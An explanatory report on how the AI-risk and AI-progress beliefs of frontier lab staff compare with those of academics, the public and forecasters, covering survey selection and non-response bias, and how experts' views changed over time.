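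Field and colleagues' recruitment methods probably affected the size of the divide. They found seven people by searching the academic literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and eight through conference workshops. Several of the workshops were on AI that improves itself or does science. The other ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, including contacts from a programme that trains AI safety researchers. Most of the academics had therefore already shown an interest in the subject, which one doctoral student thought most AI researchers never consider. A typical academic might be more sceptical than the nine in the sample, in which case the real divide is wider. But the lab researchers who spent most of an hour discussing self-improving AI may have been more interested in it than their colleagues, which would make the divide look too wide.

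Some participants may also have expressed the views that were respectable where they worked. An academic said that anyone who raised these scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", while leaders at the labs encouraged such talk. Field and colleagues kept participants anonymous, which should have made it easier to speak candidly, but people who hear only one view at work may come to hold it sincerely.

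The comment that "deep believers" often leave academia for the labs is weaker evidence of selection than it sounds, because it is lab staff's impression of their colleagues. Believers who talk about superintelligence are easier to notice than quiet sceptics who moved for the pay. Checking for selection would require asking academics for their views and then recording which of them leave for a lab.

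Severin Field, who led the interviews, had also run a larger survey by himself, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 replied. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average answers to four of the statements.

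| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

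People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to think the risks were overstated, but slightly less likely to think AGI was too distant to matter or that people could always switch off a badly behaved AI. Neither group was clearly more worried. The industry averages are all multiples of a fourteenth, which suggests they come from only 14 people. An average of 14 such answers could easily be off by 0.3 by chance, which is as large as the difference between the two groups on whether the risks were overstated.

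The safety researchers' averages come from only seven people, but they differ from the academics' averages by more than chance is likely to explain. Most of the seven came from one Cambridge fellowship, which also funded the survey. People seldom apply for an AI safety fellowship unless they already think the subject is important, so this is a clear case of people sorting themselves by belief, though into an occupation rather than a lab.

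"Industry" here means engineers and researchers at any company that works on AI. Some may have worked at frontier labs, but Field did not report them separately. His survey is a reason to doubt that people who work on AI for companies are unusually afraid of it, but it provides little evidence about staff at Anthropic or OpenAI.

### AI experts and the public

When pollsters ask about AI in general, experts are much less worried than the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center report (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025), compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. The adults came from a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses, which is better than letting people sign up. The experts had written papers or given talks for at least one of 21 AI conferences. Pew warns that the expert results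 represent only the experts who answered.

| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| AI is more likely to harm than benefit me | 15% | 43% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |

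The experts were about as worried as the public about inaccurate information and biased decisions, and both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts were much less worried than the public about how AI would affect their own lives, perhaps because many of them earn a good living from it.

Part of the gap arises because most of the experts were men. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The figure for all experts was 56%, which implies that about three-quarters of them were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50%, so the imbalance explains 6 or 7 points of the 39-point gap with the public. Differences in income and education might explain more.

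Pew's main questions were about jobs, health care, news and similar matters, so its comparison doesn't show that experts think extinction less likely than the public does. An engineer could be among the 56% who expect AI to do the country good and still give a 10% chance that it kills everyone, if she expects a wonderful outcome otherwise. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the public's answers with Wiblin in September 2025. When Pew asked people to describe the main risks in their own words, the most common fears were about losing human abilities and relationships, though a notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Wiblin said he shared those most common fears but would not put them first, and he thought few people in the AI industry would.

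### Estimates of catastrophe

Most published risk estimates come from groups other than lab staff, and some are already dated. The largest set is from the 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which had a response rate of about 15%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) quotes one of the survey's questions, on the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

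Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question, even though the broader outcome includes the narrower one and so must be at least as likely. No individual was being inconsistent, because different people answered the two versions. But a survey that gave one version to lab staff and the other to academics could find a gap caused entirely by the wording.

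An older and much smaller survey did record where people worked. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, wrote to 117 people working on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI and DeepMind. Forty-four replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be worth drastically less than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and a 20% chance of the same loss because of too little technical safety research. With 44 people spread across half a dozen organisations, there were only a few at each. The lab employees he contacted all worked on AI risk, so their answers could not have represented their companies even if everyone had replied.

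Professional forecasters are much less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events, gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%.

| Group | Year | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
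| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at leading AI venues | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| People working on long-term AI risk | 2021 | A drastically less valuable future because AI did not do what was intended | 30% |

Only the first two rows use the same question. The others differ in wording and date as well as in who answered, and Bensinger's question includes many futures in which nobody dies. Still, the estimates range from below 1% to 30%, so an average of 10% among lab staff would be higher than some outsiders' estimates and lower than others'.

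### Which comparison makes insiders look worried?

The next table groups the comparisons by result. Who counts as an "insider" differs from row to row because few surveys have reached frontier lab staff.

| Insiders | Outsiders | Belief | Insiders look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab researchers | Academics | Whether AI that does AI research is dangerous | More worried |
| AI experts | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | More worried |
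| AI staff in industry | Academics | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | About the same |
| AI staff in industry | Safety researchers | Whether catastrophic risks are overstated | Much less worried |
| AI experts | US adults | Jobs, daily life and the country's future | Much less worried |
| Anthropic staff | US adults | What AI will be able to do by 2030 | More expectant (worry not measured) |

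Only the first and last rows are about frontier lab staff, and only the first measures their worry. I think the average frontier lab researcher is probably more worried about catastrophe than the average academic in AI and less worried than the average independent safety researcher. I am much less confident about the comparison with academics for Meta than for Anthropic, because the two companies have recruited so differently.

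The comparison with the public is the most uncertain, because people's answers about extinction depend so much on how pollsters ask. Pollsters have asked several groups whether they agree with the 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates the following year. If 55% of a lab's staff agreed, they would seem less worried than the voters but more worried than the students. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could agree as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%.

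### Who answers?

People with strong views about a survey's subject may be more willing to answer it. An extreme case is the audience for a talk that Nate Soares, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave at Harvard in March 2026 about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, Kestin and Soares asked the audience the extinction question from the 2023 survey and told them to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median estimate beforehand was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in the 2023 survey.

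The extra assumption and more than two years of AI progress in between may explain some of the difference. But Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who spend an evening at a talk with that title are unusual. They also suggest that AI researchers' answers may be too low, because people who expect AI research to be dangerous are less likely to choose it as a career.

That audience is clearly not a cross-section of the public. The same kind of selection is harder to see in an emailed survey, but it could make two groups with identical views appear to differ. In an invented example, 20% of researchers at both a lab and a university put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 80% put it at 5%, so the true average in each place is 10%.

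| | Share of worried people who answer | Share of the others who answer | Overall response rate | Average among respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 20% | 10% | 12% | 13.3% |
| Lab | 15% | 30% | 27% | 7.8% |

Suppose that academics and lab staff are equally worried about AI risk. At the university, worried people are keener to answer a survey because they think the subject matters. At the lab, they are more reluctant, perhaps because they fear that a manager could identify them. The surveyor then finds that academics are 5.5 points more worried than lab staff. If worried people were reluctant at the university instead, where talk of catastrophe can seem eccentric, lab staff would appear more worried.

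The response rates in this example are realistic. Actual rates were about 10% in Field's survey, 14% for the interviews and 15% for the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, so roughly a quarter of its staff answered the August poll if the headcount was similar then. A low response rate doesn't bias the results if the people who answer hold the same views as those who don't, but surveyors usually can't check this because they don't know what the non-respondents think.

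Readers can calculate how far non-response could skew a survey result. About 1,214 of Anthropic's 1,334 respondents expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If every employee who didn't answer disagreed, the true figure for the company would be 23%, and if they all agreed, it would be 98%. Neither extreme is believable. If 70% of them agreed, the figure would be about 75%, still almost twice the public's. Non-response can't plausibly explain a gap this large, but it could easily explain a 5-point gap in risk estimates, which is the size of gap that many arguments about lab staff depend on.

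When a company preparing to sell shares surveys its own staff, employees may also feel they should sound confident about its technology, even in an anonymous poll. Worried employees would find a question about catastrophe more awkward, because some might expect their answers to end up in a newspaper. An outside organisation that kept individual answers confidential would probably get franker ones.

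### Labs, teams and seniority

Hardly any of this evidence distinguishes one frontier lab from another. Field and colleagues concealed which lab each participant worked for, and with only seven current employees across five companies, a breakdown by lab would have been useless anyway. Pew's closest equivalent compares experts at universities with those at companies of every kind. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. The difference is large, but it concerns trust in companies, which might well be higher among people who have chosen to work for one.

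Differences between teams are just as unclear. Anthropic polled people in every department, but its main findings combine their answers, giving a salesperson's the same weight as a safety researcher's. The main evidence on seniority is still Samuel Marks's remark, made without numbers, that senior employees at Anthropic are more concerned.

Individual employees sometimes publish their estimates, as Evan Hubinger did in his reply to Jacob Coxon. A collection of such statements would be a poor substitute for a survey, because people with alarming estimates have more reason to announce them and journalists have more reason to repeat them.

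A useful survey could be fairly small. If risk estimates within each lab have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a surveyor would need about 250 randomly chosen respondents at each of two labs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the labs' averages. Anthropic's August poll reached more than five times that many of its staff. Adding one question to that poll, worded as in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, would have produced the first sizeable set of risk estimates from inside a frontier lab.

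## What evidence is there that people change their minds after joining a lab?

Working at a frontier lab could change a person's estimate of AI risk in at least three ways. Staff see what new models can do, and how they misbehave, before the public does. They talk about AI with colleagues every day and may come to share their opinions. Their pay and their loyalty to the company give them reasons to believe that its work does more good than harm.

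New models and colleagues could raise or lower an employee's estimate of AI risk, depending on how the models behave and what the colleagues think. Money probably lowers it, if it has any effect. Nolan describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar public company, so its employees have a lot to lose by deciding that the work is indefensible. But they can stay without denying the danger, as Evan Hubinger has. Pay may be more likely to convince people that their lab is helping than that AI is safe.

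No lab appears to have published a study that tracks the same people's risk estimates from before they joined to afterward. The evidence consists of surveys comparing people with more and less experience of AI, and statements, with known dates, by a few prominent people.

### Do people with more experience of AI believe different things?

The title of *Working at the frontier shapes expectations for the future*, research listed on Anthropic's *Economics* page, implies that the work influences people's expectations. A difference in expectations between staff and the public could not establish this by itself, because people who already expected fast progress had more reason to apply.

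The staff and the public have had different experiences with AI. Sacher and colleagues found that 59% of Anthropic's staff said a task took them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. They also used an economic model to calculate the growth in 2030 that each person's answers implied. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, the median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff, and beliefs about time saved contributed most to the difference. People can form those beliefs from their own work, so this result fits well with staff changing their minds after joining, but it also fits with self-selection, since people who get a lot out of AI tools are more likely to want a job at a company that makes them.

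Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in studying productivity for *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. They followed the same employees over time and found that output rose as people adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people can't explain the whole increase. The same method would work for risk estimates.

Anthropic has asked its staff for much of the other information that such a study would need. Its *Claude at Work Survey* asks for each person's name, team and start date, and for the share of their work that involved AI tools twelve months earlier. The research Anthropic has published on how its staff use Claude covers topics such as fixing code, productivity and maintaining technical skills. If the company added a question about catastrophe, it could check whether longer-serving staff or heavy users of AI tools were more worried. If it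 asked again a year later, it could see which individuals had changed their minds. However, some people would be less candid if they had to give their names.

Comparing staff by length of service could also confuse the effect of time at the lab with differences between cohorts. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which summarises the findings of Wilmers and colleagues, reports that junior people fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires while the company tripled in size. Recent recruits are therefore more likely to have had a career elsewhere. If they were less worried about AI risk than longer-serving staff, their earlier careers might explain the difference, rather than their short time at Anthropic.

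Surveys of Claude users provide a rough test of whether contact with AI changes what people expect from it. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) asked users how much of their work AI could do now and how much it could do in a year. People in jobs that suit AI well gave higher figures for both, but they expected about the same increase as everyone else. The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work* quotes Anthropic as calling expectations about the pace of progress "strikingly consistent" across groups. If contact with capable AI were enough to make people expect rapid progress, users in the most suitable jobs should have expected a larger increase. However, all the respondents had chosen to use Claude, and few can have seen an unreleased model.

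Evidence on worry is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's late 2025 survey of Americans, 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use it at all. oracore.dev's *Anthropic’s survey turns AI anxiety into policy*, which quotes these figures, concludes that hands-on experience makes people less afraid. But people who fear AI may avoid using it. In a separate survey of Claude users, Anthropic found that those in the quarter of jobs most exposed to AI mentioned a threat to their job three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. Engineers at frontier labs use AI a lot and also do work that AI could do, so we can't tell from either survey whether their work would make them more or less worried, even about jobs.

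### People whose earlier views are on record

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network researcher, worked at Google from 2013 to 2023. In 2015 the *New Yorker* reported that he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070. When he resigned in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. That month he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

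Hinton seems to have changed his mind mainly about how soon powerful AI would arrive. He had been gloomy about its consequences all along. In 2015 he already thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people, and that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones.

Hinton changed his mind partly because of something he saw at work. In 2022 Google had a language model called PaLM, not yet open to the public, that could explain why a joke was funny, an ability Hinton had regarded as a milestone. But Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, changed his mind at about the same time, and he had been struck by ChatGPT, which anyone could use. Bengio told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, could arrive within two decades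 and possibly within a few years. LeCun was at Meta throughout and continued to dismiss the idea that AI threatened humanity's existence.

Two of the three prize-winners became much more worried, and one of those two had never worked at a frontier lab. Hinton and Bengio have known each other for decades and may have influenced each other, so their cases are not independent. AI researchers more widely also changed their minds, mostly about timing, as Hinton did. In the 2022 survey by Grace's group, their combined forecast gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and a year later that date was 2047. Their median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in both surveys.

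Jan Leike became more hopeful about alignment, as he explained in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, an essay he published in December 2022 while leading alignment research at OpenAI. He recalled that a few years earlier, the likely path to powerful AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch to win games, which would have taught them very little about human values, but language models learn a great deal about what people want before anyone tries to align them. He also argued that judging work is generally easier than producing it, so people could use AI to help them check the work of other AI.

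Not all outsiders became more hopeful as Leike did. In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky had published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that the first very powerful AI would kill everyone. Leike's job may explain part of the difference, because he could see his methods working on real models and had staked his career on them. But Yudkowsky had been pessimistic for years, and both men may have interpreted the news about language models to fit what they already believed. Leike was also optimistic about the technical problem rather than about his employer, whose leaders he publicly criticised when he resigned in 2024.

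Other insiders have barely changed their estimates. In 2011 Shane Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and in October 2023, after thirteen years at DeepMind, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same answer. Dario Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at between 10% and 25% in October 2023, and at 25% in September 2025, though he was answering slightly different questions and the second figure is within his earlier range. Amodei (2026) writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023–2024, so his own estimate seems to have held steady or risen a little while the worry around him declined.

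| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Outsiders over the same years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | Human-level AI no sooner than 2070 (2015) | Perhaps in 5 to 20 years (2023) | Also came to expect it sooner |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | Powerful AI would know little about human values (his own recollection) | Optimistic about alignment (2022) | Divided |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 (2011) | The same (2023) | Moved towards his view |
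| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% chance of catastrophe (2023) | 25% (2025) | Less worried than at the peak, by his account |

Some people changed their minds before they joined, and the change could be wrongly attributed to the lab. In June 2024 the *New York Times* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years at OpenAI, had once predicted AGI around 2050 but now gave it an even chance of arriving by 2027, and put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. He had published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of rapid progress, in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, so much of the change had probably happened by then.

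Joe Carlsmith's estimate also rose before he joined a lab. In a 2021 report, he gave about a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He raised this to more than 10% the following year, more than three years before he joined Anthropic. When he announced the move, he gave a probability in the double digits. A later estimate from him would be unusually informative because the earlier ones are public, but measuring the change from 2021 would overstate Anthropic's influence on him.

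### Does seeing progress first-hand explain what insiders think?

Labs often suggest that their staff know things outsiders don't. Anthropic says that the Anthropic Institute, which it set up to study AI's effects on society, has access to information that "only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". In a conversation transcribed by Coconote, one of Anthropic's founders remembers using GPT-2 to write fake news articles in an English airport and messaging Dario Amodei that it actually worked and might have huge policy implications.

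In the August 2026 survey, staff and the public largely agreed about what AI can already do but disagreed about 2030. If better access were the main explanation, one would expect them to disagree about the present too. An employee could answer that staff have the advantage of seeing how fast things change. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Someone who had watched that happen might well expect much more by 2030, while an outsider who occasionally tries a chatbot would have no similar experience.

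Publishing inside information should also bring outsiders closer to the staff's view. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* released some previously internal figures, including one showing that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. A pollster could show these figures to a random half of a public sample and ask everyone what they expect by 2030. If the two halves gave similar answers, that would count against the idea that the public merely lacks the facts, although people might also be unmoved because they distrust a company's claims about its own product or find a number less persuasive than daily experience.

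People with the same access often disagree about danger, though one would expect them to tend to agree. Hubinger and Jacob Coxon both worked at Anthropic and agreed that the risk was high, but they disagreed about whether a careful lab should carry on. LeCun spent twelve years at Meta without coming to fear the technology. Working closely with language models gave Leike a reason for hope.

First-hand experience therefore plausibly explains some of the gap in how soon people expect powerful AI, though Bengio and the researchers surveyed in 2023 changed their estimates substantially on public evidence alone. First-hand experience is a much weaker explanation for differences over how dangerous powerful AI would be.

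### How selection and influence combine

People who are open to an idea may join a lab because of it and then respond more strongly to what they find there. Suppose two researchers see the same worrying test result. Nadia joined the lab because she already took the danger seriously. She starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe and thinks the result is four times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one, so her odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. Paul is a sceptic who would normally work elsewhere. He starts at 2% and thinks the result is only one and a half times as likely in the dangerous world, so his odds rise from 1:49 to 1.5:49, or 3%.

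| | Works elsewhere | Works at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 10% | 31% |
| Paul | 2% | 3% |

If Nadia takes the lab job and Paul doesn't, their estimates of AI risk end up 29 points apart. They differed by 8 points beforehand, so a researcher could attribute 8 points to selection and the other 21 to the lab's influence on Nadia. But the lab would have moved Paul by only 1 point, so she could also attribute 1 point to influence and 28 to selection. Both calculations are correct. The 20-point difference between them exists only because the lab hires people like Nadia and then shows them results that would barely move Paul. Subtracting the staff's average estimate on arrival from their average today always measures influence the first way, so it can make a lab look far more persuasive than it would be with a random recruit.

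Recruits also have some choice over who influences them. A worried engineer may ask to join a safety team, where she will hear more reasons to worry, while a colleague who joined for the products will work with people who like them. Pay could also influence people who don't care about money, because they can absorb opinions from colleagues whose shares have made it easier to believe that nothing is wrong.

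Choosing a job might strengthen the beliefs behind the choice, but a change in someone's stated beliefs after joining a lab isn't enough to show this. Since the 1950s psychologists have asked people to rate some objects, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them again. People usually rate the chosen object higher and the rejected one lower the second time, which suggests that choosing changed their preferences. But Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, found a similar pattern when people gave both sets of ratings before they chose, so the choice could not have caused it. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice partly reveals what someone preferred all along. An engineer who puts AI risk at 15% in a survey, accepts a job at Anthropic and says 20% a month later may always have been closer to 20%.

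Influence can also cause selection, because an employee whose views change enough may resign. A survey of current staff will then miss her. If the people whose views change most are the most likely to leave, such surveys will understate how much working at a lab changes people's views.

### Why memoirs, resignation letters and forum posts mislead

Published accounts overrepresent people who changed their minds, because those who didn't usually see no reason to write about it. We know that Legg's and Amodei's views have barely changed only because interviewers keep asking about them. An engineer who put the risk at 3% when joining Google DeepMind in 2018, and still does, would probably never have published either estimate.

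People may also change what they say publicly because they have become more or less free to speak. Hinton said he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. His public statements would have become more alarming in May 2023 even if his private views had shifted a year earlier. Current employees have to be more careful. Carlsmith spoke only for himself when he explained his move to Anthropic, but he shared the post with the communications staff of both his old and new employers before publishing it.

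People also misremember what they used to believe. Leike described his earlier expectations, and the founder told the story about GPT-2, when they already knew how things had turned out. The founder was also reminiscing with colleagues about how they came to start a company together, and in that setting a moment of sudden insight is easier to remember than months of uncertainty. Someone who resigns in protest is instead tempted to remember being more hopeful at the start than they were, because that makes the disappointment seem greater. Resignation letters are also written to persuade, and a change of mind is more persuasive than a worry the writer had from the beginning.

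Forum posts come mostly from people already in the AI safety community, so they cover Anthropic and OpenAI much better than Meta or xAI. Statements that people published before they joined a lab are more reliable than later recollections, because the writers didn't yet know what they would think after joining. But most of those writers, like Carlsmith and Kokotajlo, had already spent years thinking about AI risk, which is partly why the labs wanted them. An engineer who had never considered the subject before joining might change her mind far more, but she would have left no earlier estimate to compare with her later views.
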